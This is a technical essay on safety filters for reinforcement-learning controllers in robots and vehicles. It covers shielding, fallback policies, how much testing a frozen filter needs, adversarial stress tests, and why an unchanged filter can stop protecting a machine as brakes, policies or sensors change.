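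Filters are often too cautious because exact safe sets are hard to calculate. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed a "shield" that interferes only with actions that could endanger safety. They calculate it from a simplified model with a finite number of states. Where the model leaves out a detail, they must assume the worst, so the shield may block actions that are safe on the real machine. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, safe sets calculated in advance may also be far smaller than the largest possible one.

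*FAITH* directly measures this loss of performance. A simulated object moves along a line, like the vehicle, and must stay between two boundaries, although its goals lie beyond them. A policy trained with an exact filter achieved a return of −219.4, almost identical to the calculated optimum. A policy trained with a cruder filter, which ignored the limit on acceleration, achieved −241.4, about 10% worse. Loosening the cruder filter raised the return to −187.5, but then no run was safe.

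### Where real systems depart from the theorem

The least realistic assumption is that the filter is perfect. Calculating a filter exactly becomes impractical for machines with more than about six continuous state variables, such as positions and speeds, and a legged robot has dozens. Engineers therefore train a network to approximate the filter, and the network may block safe actions in some states and allow unsafe ones in others.

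The theorem also assumes that the machine and its surroundings always respond to actions in the same way, which is no longer true once the brakes wear.

The machine must start inside Ω*, which engineers can usually arrange. Staying there is harder, because Ω* is defined using only the disturbances the designers consider possible. If they allowed for a shove of any strength, there might be no safe states left. They therefore have to assume a maximum strength, and a stronger shove can push the machine into a state where no safe action exists and a perfect filter is undefined.

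Operators can more easily ensure that the machine uses the same filter in training and in service, at least until the filter needs correcting.

Even if all these conditions hold, training may not find the best policy. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, studied a problem they call action aliasing. When the vehicle is 25 m from an obstacle, for example, the filter replaces gentle acceleration, hard acceleration and constant speed with full braking. All three proposals earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't indicate which was closest to right, and learning can stall.

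The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the square of the correction. This gives the policy a direction in which to improve, but it also changes the goal, because the policy is now trained to avoid corrections as well as to perform the task. With one of the two learning algorithms that Markgraf and colleagues tested, the penalty clearly helped in balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor, but it slightly reduced performance in a navigation task where the best route passes close to obstacles.

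### Results in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated two-wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of test tasks. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the other, it had to drive round a circle as fast as possible without crossing a wall.

The group first trained a fallback policy and a network that estimates whether a state is safe, and built two filters from them. One relies on the network's estimate. The other simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the car can reach a safe stop.

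Task policies were trained five times on each task, for 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task. The simulating filter allowed no violations. The estimating filter allowed some, but fewer than either of the two methods without a filter. Those methods were ordinary reinforcement learning that ended an attempt after a violation, and constrained policy optimisation, which limits the expected amount of violation.

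With either filter, the final return was at least as high as with either alternative. On the circle task, the simulating filter also led to faster learning and a significantly higher return. The group suggests this is because trying to go faster near a wall causes many crashes, and with the filter the policy doesn't have to learn by crashing.

The figure of zero applies only to the second stage of training. The safety policy had already trained for 2 million steps, 13 to 20 times as long as the task policies, in a simulator where crashes did no harm. The simulating filter also seems to have predicted the car's motion using the same simulator the car drove in. A filter on a real machine would have to rely on a less accurate model.

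### Safety to Competence

Caution can be especially harmful to performance in a competitive game, because an opponent can exploit it. Safety to Competence, the two-stage method that Wu and colleagues used for their four-legged robots, includes an extension of the theorem to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

They measure a policy's *exploitability*, which is how far its result falls below that of perfect play when the opponent targets its weaknesses. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. They prove that if both players have perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game between players who use only safe strategies. If a player could gain by switching to another safe strategy, the same switch would also help in the filtered game, because the filter does not change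 safe actions. The proof does not cover an opponent who is willing to crash.

Wu and colleagues compared their method with four others that train one policy for both safety and success:

- *Early termination* ends the attempt after a violation.
- *Reward penalty* deducts points for violations.
- *Constrained policy optimisation* limits expected violations, as in the Safety Gymnasium tests.
- *Lagrangian training* uses a penalty that adjusts itself to keep violations within a budget.

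The researchers tested each baseline method without a filter and with their own filter added after training, for eight baselines in total. When both robots were trying to score, Safety to Competence won 76.5% of its games, while the best baseline won 56.0%. Safety to Competence avoided violations in 90.0% of games. Lagrangian training with a filter was slightly safer, at 91.5%, but won only 44.6% of its games. Against Safety to Competence, the toughest opponent won 11% more of the games than it lost. Against the baselines, this margin was between 54% and 75%.

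In a second game, one robot attacked and the other defended:

| Training method | Wins without filter | Wins with filter | Safe games without filter | Safe games with filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Early termination | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Reward penalty | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
| Lagrangian training | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |
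| Safety to Competence | – | 77.5% | – | 87.9% |

Adding the filter after training reduced the win rate of three of the four methods by 10 to 22 percentage points. Their policies kept proposing unsafe actions, and the filter kept interrupting them. Under early termination, the filter did not make play safer.

On a real field against a human, the robot trained with Safety to Competence succeeded in 7 of 10 attacks and 7 of 10 defences. The best alternative, early termination without a filter, succeeded in 5 attacks and 6 defences. Ten trials in each role are too few to establish the size of the advantage.

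Even with the filter, violations occurred in 10 to 12% of the simulated games. Wu and colleagues leave open how much of their guarantee holds when the filter makes such errors. Still, the experiments suggest that a policy can benefit greatly from training with an imperfect filter.

### Training the filter and the task policy together

*FAITH* takes a different approach by training the filter, the safety critic and the task policy side by side. The designer supplies a harm function, which is positive during a violation and increases with its severity. The safety critic estimates Q(s, a), the worst harm that will follow action a even if the robot then does its best to limit it. The filter is a network that changes a proposed action a into a′, and its training minimises

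‖a′ − a‖² + λ · max(0, Q(s, a′) + δ).

The squared distance keeps corrections small. The rest penalises actions whose predicted harm is above −δ, where δ is a safety margin. The weight λ increases during training until safety takes priority over keeping corrections small.

This formula still works when no safe action exists. Every action then incurs a penalty, and with a large λ the filter chooses roughly the one with the least predicted harm. It needs no separate recovery policy.

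The developers tested the method on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints. The robot had to follow walking commands while keeping every part of its body out of areas that represented people. They compared it with a hand-designed filter at several levels of caution, using 4,096 runs for each:

| Filter | Safe runs | Return |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Hand-designed, most cautious | 99.95% | 2,094 |
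| Hand-designed, slightly less cautious | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Hand-designed, moderate | 99.71% | 2,362 |
| Hand-designed, least cautious | 94.80% | 2,373 |
| *FAITH* | 99.95% | 2,365 |

*FAITH* kept 97% of the unfiltered return. With the hand-designed filter, switching from the moderate setting to the most cautious one cut unsafe runs from about 12 to 2 but lowered the return by 11%. The comparison between the two kinds of filter is less clear-cut, because the hand-designed one corrected a policy that had never trained with it.

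In a harder test, the robot received a push at the start of each run. *FAITH* kept 85.45% of runs safe, compared with 21.53% without a filter and 84.52% with the best hand-designed setting. Its return was 80, against about 116 for that setting, because it sacrificed the robot's balance to keep clear of the person. The test counted only intrusions into the protected area as unsafe, so a fall away from the person counted as safe. *FAITH* also showed this behaviour on a real humanoid, but did not measure how reliably it worked.

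The developers keep updating the filter during training, so it learns from the situations that the task policy gets into as the policy improves. They can start without a model of the robot's motion or a finished filter. In the test with the object on a line, the learned boundary closely matched the true one in the states the object visited.

Letting the filter keep changing improved performance little, if at all. A new task policy trained with a finished, frozen filter scored 18.5 on a Safety Gymnasium driving task, compared with 19.2 for joint training, and both were safe in every run. A task policy trained without accounting for the filter's corrections scored 9.0, and some of its runs were unsafe.

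However, the frozen filter in that experiment had been trained alongside a task policy. A filter trained entirely in advance might be less accurate in situations that only a skilled task policy reaches. Engineers could therefore train the filter and a task policy together in a simulator, then freeze the filter and validate it before the machine enters service.

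## How much evidence is needed before the safety part is locked?

Engineers who lock a safety filter and its fallback policy need both to work with task policies that do not exist yet. The filter must block every dangerous action a task policy proposes, the switch to the fallback policy must happen in time, and the fallback policy must succeed from every state in which it may take over. A few thousand test runs can show that failures are rarer than one in a thousand. Aviation and road traffic require much lower failure rates, which take far too long to demonstrate by testing alone. A mathematical proof can cover every future task policy, but it applies only to a model of the machine.

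### What the filter and fallback must do

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) built these requirements into a programming framework for drones. Like Simplex, it pairs an untrusted controller with a safe one, which takes over if the drone could leave the safe region before the next check. The safe controller must keep the drone inside that region and bring it to a smaller, safer one before the untrusted controller can resume. In the group's tests, an off-the-shelf autopilot flew well most of the time but overshot at high speed and hit obstacles.

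Timing needs separate tests. In the braking example, checking every tenth of a second added 2 m to the vehicle's 25 m stopping distance. If the sensor readings are also half a second old, the vehicle travels another 10 m before the filter can react. A filter that passed tests that used readings with no delay would brake too late. Desai and colleagues assume that the drone's estimate of its own state is accurate within known bounds, and that assumption also needs evidence.

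A safe fallback may not exist. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, point out that a car or taxiing aircraft can easily brake to a standstill, but that stopping on a highway or runway may not be the safest option. They also doubt that a simple monitor can recognise every danger. For example, spotting another aircraft on the runway may take software as complex as the software being monitored. This is less of a problem for dangers that simple sensors can measure, such as a robot's tilt or its distance from a wall.

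### Why tests with today's task policy are not enough

The task policy determines which states the machine visits and which actions the filter has to judge. Test runs therefore measure the failure rate of a specific policy and filter together.

Suppose a filter misjudges the stopping distance on wet downhill bends. If the current cautious policy takes such a bend at speed once in ten million journeys, three million test journeys will probably not expose the error. Because fast cornering saves time, an update might then make the policy do this once in a hundred journeys. The filter's failure rate would be 100,000 times higher, even though its weights had not changed. SQRL's safety proof avoids this problem by assuming that the first-stage data cover everything that happens later.

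Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, found that even a more cautious setting can lead a filter into unfamiliar situations. In their simulation, a car had to overtake another vehicle while a third approached. The task policy did nothing to avoid them, and the car crashed or left the road in 46% of runs. The researchers trained five filters that differed only in their random starting weights, and adding one reduced the failure rate to between 2% and 22%.

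The worst filter had the largest safety margin because the group's method corrects for overestimated safety, and this filter's critic overestimated safety the most. Its fallback policy therefore often took over far from any danger, in situations it had rarely encountered in training. The group thinks this made its behaviour unpredictable, though 50 runs per filter are too few to be sure.

Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024) note in *One Filter to Deploy Them All* that some critics estimate the risk of following one particular policy, so engineers must retrain them whenever they fine-tune that policy. Their own filter can depend less on the task policy because its network estimates whether *any* sequence of actions could keep a four-legged robot from colliding, even under the worst disturbance within an estimated limit. They report that the filter worked with learned planners, conventional planners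 and a human operator who deliberately steered towards obstacles.

### Random and adversarial proposers

Engineers cannot test the safety part with future policies, but they can use artificial ones. The simplest artificial policy proposes random actions, which tests many individual actions but few purposeful sequences. If a failure requires one particular sequence of ten actions, with ten choices at each step, a random policy has a one in ten billion chance of producing it per attempt. A trained policy could learn the same sequence if it were rewarded for it.

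An adversarial proposer is a policy trained with a reward for making the filter fail, so it searches for weaknesses that random actions would miss. Wu and colleagues used one to train their robots' filters. Validation needs a new adversary, because a filter may have learned to resist only the one it trained against.

An adversary can also control the surroundings. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a simulated four-legged robot had to jump a 25 cm gap while a trained policy pushed its body with up to 30 newtons of force, choosing the location and direction of each push. The researchers ran 1,000 attempts per filter and measured both safety and success. A filter designed only to avoid failure rarely let the robot complete the jump. Another filter often got the robot across but left it vulnerable to failure on landing.

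*LEAP-CBF* (2026) describes a similar test on a real robot, which walked between four points while a small drone flew near it. The drone had always kept a constant speed and heading in training, but in the test it turned towards the robot at random. The robot also followed a task controller that the filters had not trained with. When the drone turned into the robot's path, the robot collided with it when using one established type of filter but avoided it when using the new one.

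Even without an adversary, harder test conditions can reveal large differences between safety filters. In *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026) tested five filters on a simulated humanoid robot. With five obstacles, four of the filters had no collisions, so engineers could not have used this test to choose between those four. With 15 obstacles, all five had collisions, and the robot spent between 35 and 314 time steps in collision, depending on the filter. With 30, the range was 96 to 646, and a different filter did best. The tests used one task and few repetitions, so the rankings may not hold elsewhere.

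Engineers can use adversarial tests to find weaknesses in the filter, but they need a representative sample of runs to estimate how often it will fail in service, because an adversary makes rare situations common. If one adversary finds no failures, a better one still might.

The end of training does not show that a filter is ready either. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), filter training ends when the average length of the test runs stops improving. The developers chose this rule to save time. Meeting it shows that further training has stopped helping, but the filter may still be unsafe.

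### How many clean runs?

Suppose the filter fails in any given run with probability p, and the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers commonly require 95% confidence, which means choosing n so that a filter with failure rate p would pass only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. If engineers decide in advance to allow one or two failures, they need more runs:

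| Failure rate to rule out | Runs with no failures | Runs with one failure | Runs with two failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

If they retrain the filter after a failure, the count returns to zero, because the earlier runs tested a different filter.

Tabbara and colleagues describe the probability of a safe run, after N tests with k failures, by a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. With no failures, this gives the formula above. Their five filters working together failed in 2 of 50 runs, or 4%. By this calculation, the true failure rate could be as high as about 12%.

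The formula also shows how much testing freezing can save. Showing that a frozen filter's failure rate is below one in a million would take 3 million runs, done once. If engineers instead retested the whole controller to the same standard after each of 20 updates, they would need 60 million runs. At ten seconds per run, that is about 19 years of simulated driving compared with one.

This saving depends on the evidence carrying over to new task policies. If an update makes some kinds of run up to 100 times more common than they were in the tests, the failure rate could be up to 100 times higher. To guarantee a failure rate of at most one in a million after the update, engineers would have to show a rate of at most one in 100 million beforehand, which takes 300 million runs. That is five times as many as retesting everything would take.

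Engineers can reduce the number of runs by testing the filter only on dangerous proposals. If the task policy makes such a proposal in one run in a thousand, and the filter fails on one in a thousand of those, the overall failure rate is one in a million. Showing that the filter fails no more often than that on dangerous proposals takes only about 3,000 tests without a failure, provided the tests represent the dangers that the policy will create. But updating the policy can make dangerous proposals more common, especially if it has learned to rely on the filter, as some of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' drone policies did.

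### When the runs are not independent

The formula assumes that each run is a new, independent sample of the conditions the machine will meet in service. For neural networks in aircraft, Cima and colleagues likewise require both the test data and the operational data to come from the intended operating conditions.

Repeated runs on the same few test tracks are not independent. Suppose engineers run 100 tests on each of 30 road layouts without a failure, and the layout alone determines whether the filter works. Their 3,000 runs give only 30 independent results, which rule out a failure rate above roughly 10%, whereas 3,000 independent results would rule out one above roughly 0.1%. A simulator can cause a similar problem. If it gives the tyres too much grip, every run contains the same error, and more runs will not reveal it.

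For cameras, engineers can compare properties such as brightness and contrast between test images and images from service. A mismatch shows that the tests were unrepresentative, but a match does not prove that they were representative, because images can differ in many other ways.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the filter's switching rule during operation. The filter estimates a range for how safe a proposed action is and switches to the fallback policy if that range suggests danger. In simulation, this led to fewer violations than a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar situations. However, the guarantee limits how often the range is wrong in the long run, not how often the machine crashes. Because the switching rule keeps changing, the safety part is also no longer fully frozen.

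### Failures too rare to test for

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* applied the same formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Measuring a similar death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries.

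Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015. Waymo, the successor to Google's project, drove about 39 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, according to company figures cited by IIHS, a road safety institute funded by US insurers. At that rate, 275 million miles would take about seven years. Those miles would all count as a test of one controller only if Waymo left its software unchanged throughout.

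Aviation sets an even harder target. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years. Ruling out a higher failure rate with 95% confidence would take three times as long.

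Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could save time by extrapolating from the bugs they had already fixed. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Extrapolation is even riskier for a learned filter, because retraining it to fix one failure can introduce another.

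Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. Many of the learned filters in these experiments are far below this limit. A few hundred runs are enough to expose a filter that fails 2% of the time.

### Proving the filter safe

A proof can cover proposals that nobody has tested, but learned filters are hard to analyse. *FAITH* gives a mathematical result for an ideal filter and states that this does not guarantee the safety of its trained one. In *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong and Jagannathan (2021) avoid this difficulty by proving that simple controllers are safe before training a neural network under their protection.

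They start with a model of how the machine moves:

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + Δt(Aₜsₜ + Bₜaₜ) + w

Here sₜ is the machine's state, aₜ is the action and Δt is the length of a step. The matrices Aₜ and Bₜ describe how the state and the action affect the motion, and w is a disturbance, such as wind, that stays within fixed bounds. The method then has four steps:

1. Standard control theory supplies a family of linear controllers, which calculate each command as a weighted sum of the state variables. The controllers differ because the software varies the assumed costs and dynamics.
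2. A search program tries different orders of controllers, with a possible change every 100 steps. For each order, it calculates all the states that the machine could reach from any permitted starting state under any permitted disturbance.
3. If none of those states is unsafe over the whole period, the program has proved that order of controllers safe.
4. The neural network then trains for performance. Before each action, a filter calculates where it could lead. If every possible next state is one that the proof covers, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it uses the linear controller's action.

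The proof does not depend on how the network chooses its actions, so engineers can keep training the network without redoing the proof. In the experiments, the filtered networks had no safety violations during training. Without the filter, the same training method led to anywhere from 3 violations to 3.6 million, depending on the task. The filtered networks also earned a higher reward on 19 of 24 tasks.

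The largest system the program could verify within an hour had 896 state variables, far more than a typical robot has, but it consisted of 32 stacked copies of a 28-variable helicopter model. A single machine of that size whose parts all affect one another might be much harder to verify.

The guarantee lasts for a fixed number of steps, 500 or 1,000 in these experiments. It holds only if the machine starts within the permitted range, responds as the matrices predict and meets no disturbance beyond the bounds, and if the filter knows the machine's current state. Real machines are rarely exactly linear, so Xiong and Jagannathan suggest using a linear approximation and counting its error as part of the disturbance. However, a larger disturbance makes it harder to find controllers that are provably safe. A proof of this kind for the vehicle would hold with any task policy, but it would no longer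 apply if the brakes were worn.

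## Why can an unchanged safety component stop protecting?

Freezing keeps a safety component's parameters at the values engineers validated, but the component's protection also depends on the task policy, the machine, the surroundings and the sensors, all of which can change. For example, suppose a frozen rule starts braking 25 m from an obstacle, which is just enough to stop from 20 m/s at a deceleration of 8 m/s². If brake wear reduces the deceleration to 6 m/s², the vehicle needs 33.3 m to stop and hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2·6·25) = 10 m/s (36 km/h).

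Even slight wear that reduces braking to 7.5 m/s², about 6% less than when new, leaves the vehicle moving at 5 m/s when it reaches the obstacle.

### Critics that depend on the task policy

The braking rule makes no assumption about the task policy, but many learned safety critics do. The risk of an action depends on what the machine does next, and designers can define that in two ways:

- Qπ(s, a) is the risk if the machine takes action a in state s and then follows a particular policy π.
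- Q*(s, a) is the risk if the machine takes action a and then responds as safely as possible.

*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) defines both quantities for settings where the machine must infer its task from its observations. SQRL, which trains a safety critic before fine-tuning, uses Qπ. Srinivasan and colleagues define the risk under the pre-trained policy with the safety mask switched on.

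Suppose the pre-trained policy brakes at 8 m/s² when it must stop. At 30 m from an obstacle, the critic correctly assigns a low risk to driving on for another tenth of a second. Fine-tuning then rewards a smooth ride, and the new policy never brakes harder than 6 m/s². The frozen critic still assigns the same low risk at 30 m, although the new policy needs 33.3 m to stop.

As the gap shrinks towards 25 m, the critic does start to reject driving on. But SQRL's mask can choose only from actions that the task policy proposes, and full braking is no longer among them. The vehicle hits the obstacle at about 10 m/s, as it did with worn brakes, although its brakes are now in perfect condition. Srinivasan and colleagues' proof assumes that the pre-trained policy gives every action some chance of being chosen. Fine-tuning can make that chance so small that the necessary action never appears among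 the candidates.

A separate recovery policy keeps the necessary action available. However, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the critic in Recovery RL can be too cautious because it still estimates the safety of the task policy. The paper compares the critic to a beginner who drives off a narrow road several times and concludes that narrow roads are dangerous. The beginner could practise there safely with an expert ready to take the wheel.

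They instead train the critic on the recovery policy, so that it approximates Q*. They divide states into failures, *dead ends* (from which every policy leads to failure) and safe states. If the machine's motion is predictable and failure follows within H steps of entering a dead end, the lowest achievable risk is 0 in a safe state and at least γ^(H−1) in a dead end. An action that leads into a dead end therefore has risk of at least γ^H, and one that keeps a safe escape open has risk 0, so a threshold of γ^H separates the two kinds of action exactly. For a vehicle with a top speed of 20 m/s, H is about 25 checks (2.5 seconds), so with γ = 0.95 the threshold is about 0.28.

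Because Q* never exceeds Qπ, this critic allows every policy that a critic based on the task policy would allow, and often more. Fine-tuning the task policy can't make Q* out of date, because Q* is defined independently of the task policy. Zhang and colleagues keep the critic and the recovery policy fixed during task training, partly to give the task policy a stable environment to learn in.

A trained critic only approximates Q*. Zhang and colleagues train their critic on recorded data. Their method is more sensitive to gaps in that data than Recovery RL is, because an error about one action can spread to the estimates for many earlier steps. They therefore train the critic without using its estimates for unrecorded actions. The recovery policy may still try an unrecorded action when all the recorded ones are dangerous.

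### Training that exploits the filter's mistakes

Any learned filter is likely to classify some unsafe states as safe. Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026) call these *false positive* states in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*. They note that a learned filter may perform well overall but fail in small, critical regions.

As with the wet downhill bends, an update can make the task policy visit those regions more often, and training for speed may even favour them. Suppose a delivery robot has 100 possible routes, each with a dangerous shortcut. The filter blocks 99 of the shortcuts and mistakenly allows one, so its error rate across the shortcuts is 1% however the robot chooses its route. A robot that picks routes at random takes the route with the mistake about once in 100 trips. A robot trained for speed soon takes it every time, because it is the only route with a shortcut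 left.

A task policy can therefore act like an adversary without any reward for causing failures, as long as the filter's mistakes save time. A critic that approximates Q* has the same weakness, because the weakness comes from the approximation.

### Changes to the machine

According to *LBA-CBF* (2026), a safety filter "is only as trustworthy as the dynamics model" it uses to predict how the machine responds to commands. An unknown load, a gust of wind or a change in tyre grip can make that model wrong.

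Only some changes are dangerous. Tonkens and colleagues distinguish changes that shrink the true safe set, such as weaker motors or stronger disturbances, from changes that enlarge it. If a mechanic fits brakes that slow the vehicle at 10 m/s², it needs only 20 m to stop. The frozen rule then brakes 5 m earlier than necessary, which is slower but still safe.

Daneshmand and colleagues reported in SLowRL that a safety component trained only in simulation inherits the simulator's errors, so it may be wrong as soon as it runs on a real machine. In another experiment, they moved a walking policy to a different simulator and froze the network that estimates future reward. With the network frozen, its final error was 0.2, compared with 0.007 when it could adapt, and the robot never learned a good gait. This supports the point only indirectly, because the network estimated reward rather than danger,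 and the result does not show how much freezing would harm a safety critic.

One response is to train the safety component for a range of machines instead of one, as was done with SLowRL's recovery policy. Adversarial training similarly exposes the component to the worst disturbances within a chosen limit.

Engineers could assume from the start that the vehicle's brakes deliver only 6 m/s² and set the rule to 33.3 m. The vehicle would then stay safe as its brakes wore from 8 to 6 m/s², but it would brake about 8 m too early when they were new. If they wore down to 5 m/s², it would still hit the obstacle at about 8 m/s. Daneshmand and colleagues acknowledge both drawbacks, saying that training on varied simulations tends to produce overly conservative policies and that assuming the real world falls within the simulated range is often unrealistic.

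### New obstacles, new rules and new sensors

Whether a new obstacle defeats a frozen filter depends on whether the filter has obstacle positions built in or measures them as the robot moves. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) uses a fixed filter that measures them. It takes 120 laser distance readings around a four-legged robot and predicts the robot's position at 20 moments during a stopping manoeuvre. This gives 2,400 distance checks, none of which depends on a stored map.

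They trained the task policy through this filter, and the robot succeeded in 73.3% and 76.7% of attempts on two real-world courses. In simulated layouts that differed greatly from the training layouts, it succeeded 61.4% of the time, but only 6.2% when the training algorithm ignored how the filter's corrections changed the effect of each proposed action. Success therefore depended on the task policy learning to work with the filter, as well as on the filter's design. These success rates do not measure how often the robot collided with something.

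The definition of failure can also change. If an operator now requires vehicles to stop at least 2 m short of a pedestrian, a rule that stops the vehicle exactly at the obstacle breaks the new requirement at every emergency stop from full speed. *FAITH*'s filter, which could sacrifice the humanoid's balance to avoid a person, would be inadequate for an operator who also counted falls as failures.

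Updated sensors or perception software can change what a filter's inputs mean. Suppose the old software measured the distance to the near edge of an obstacle, and an update measures the distance to its centre, 2 m further away. The filter still brakes at a reading of 25 m, but the true gap is 23 m, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2·8·23) ≈ 5.7 m/s. If the filter shares perception layers with the task policy, ordinary task training can also change what its inputs mean.

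### Adapting without retraining

A filter can respond to new information without retraining. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators*, simulated a robot that moves floating objects by pushing water. They trained a network to predict where the objects would go, then used it without retraining. Their online filter corrected each command using the latest observation, while an offline filter needed the whole sequence of commands in advance. The online filter increased the share of safe runs by up to 22%. The two filters differed in when they acted and what information they had, so the result is not evidence that frozen weights fail.

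That filter has one feature that would be dangerous in a vehicle. If the correction it calculates exceeds a set limit, it lets the original command through in case its model is wrong. This may avoid an unnecessary jolt when the filter is used with floating objects, but with brakes it could cancel the emergency stop.

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, keep the network weights fixed but let the filter estimate hidden properties such as friction. They first train several networks, g₁ to gₖ, each of which represents one pattern of motion. The filter predicts the next state with a weighted sum:

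ŝ′ = b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + bₖgₖ(s, a)

As the machine moves, the software recalculates the coefficients b₁ to bₖ to fit the machine's recent movements as closely as possible. For example, if a vehicle had braked less strongly than predicted in its last few stops, the new coefficients would give a longer predicted stopping distance. The filter then rejects proposed actions whose predicted outcomes come too close to danger.

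Kwon and colleagues' safety filter sets its margin by *conformal prediction*, which uses the size of past errors. With 99 recorded errors and a target of 95% coverage, the margin is the 95th smallest error. This works if the next error is typical of the earlier ones, which is not the case just after a sudden change. Adaptive versions adjust the margin as errors arrive, but this takes time. The proof relates prediction error to the *average* rate of violations, so it does not rule out an accident while the filter is still adjusting. In simulation, the method had fewer violations than the alternatives and handled hidden properties that were absent from its training.

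*LBA-CBF* tries to shorten the delay. It keeps a set of candidate models and compares their recent predictions with what happened, instead of gradually correcting one estimate. For the vehicle, engineers could prepare models for brakes that deliver 8, 7, 6 and 5 m/s². The filter could switch from the 25 m rule to the 33.3 m rule as soon as the 6 m/s² model fitted best.

Both methods need movements that reveal the change. A vehicle that has not braked hard since its brakes wore down may have produced no evidence that they are weak, and the first clear evidence could come during an emergency.

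### Recalculating the safe set

Tonkens and colleagues let the filter's safety function change while the machine operates. This function, h(x), is positive in states that the filter treats as safe and negative in states that it treats as unsafe. Their method, RefineCBF, starts from the existing function and repeatedly applies the update

h(x) ← min{ℓ(x), h(x) + Δ·R(x)}.

Here ℓ(x) is the current distance from failure, and Δ is a short time step. R(x) is the rate at which h changes if the machine responds as well as possible to the worst disturbance. If h would fall even with the best response, the update lowers h(x). Repeated updates spread low values of h from an obstacle back to the states from which the machine can no longer avoid it. RefineCBF updates every point on a grid of states. A faster version, HJ-Patch, updates only those points near the edge of the safe set that may have become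 unsafe.

The group tested HJ-Patch and RefineCBF on a simulated wheeled robot that discovered obstacles as it drove. Recalculating the safe set from scratch took too long, and the robot collided. The robot also collided when its filter combined a separate safety function for each obstacle, because this treated an unsafe gap between two obstacles as safe. HJ-Patch avoided a collision in 9 of 10 runs on an ordinary processor. In the other run, two successive updates reached the filter late, which may explain the failure. RefineCBF needed a graphics processor to run fast enough.

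Updating the safety component can also improve performance. In another simulation, a drone with a fixed fallback manoeuvre got stuck behind an obstacle on the way to its goal. When RefineCBF added newly visible free space to the safe set, the drone flew over the obstacle and reached its goal. RefineCBF also adapted to unexpected obstacles and wind on real ground vehicles and drones.

However, the machine may be unprotected during the transition. The controllers in the simulations issued 50 commands a second, but the safety function usually changed one to three times a second, so the filter used each version for roughly 17 to 50 commands. A vehicle moving at 20 m/s would travel 7 to 20 m in that time, and the function may need several updates to become correct.

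RefineCBF does not guarantee safety until its calculation converges. A more cautious version first shrinks the safe set until it contains no false positives (unsafe states marked as safe), and only then lets it grow. The number of false positives never rises between updates, provided the environment does not change again. But Tonkens and colleagues point out that the machine may already be in one of those states.

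For example, suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and its brakes suddenly weaken from 8 to 6 m/s² when it is 28 m from an obstacle. The vehicle was safe a moment earlier but now needs 33.3 m to stop. Even an instant update followed by full braking would only reduce the collision speed from 10 to √(400 − 2·6·28) = 8 m/s. The machine also needs a way to detect that its brakes have weakened in order to trigger the update.

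### Repairing a certificate and retraining a filter

Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, update a mathematical proof of safety instead. A *barrier certificate* is a function B that meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 in every permitted starting state.
- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
- From any state x that is not unsafe, the next state x′ satisfies B(x′) ≤ λB(x), where λ is between 0 and 1.

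A machine that starts with B at or below zero can therefore never reach a state where B is positive, so it never becomes unsafe. If someone places a new obstacle where B is negative, the second condition fails there and the certificate is no longer valid.

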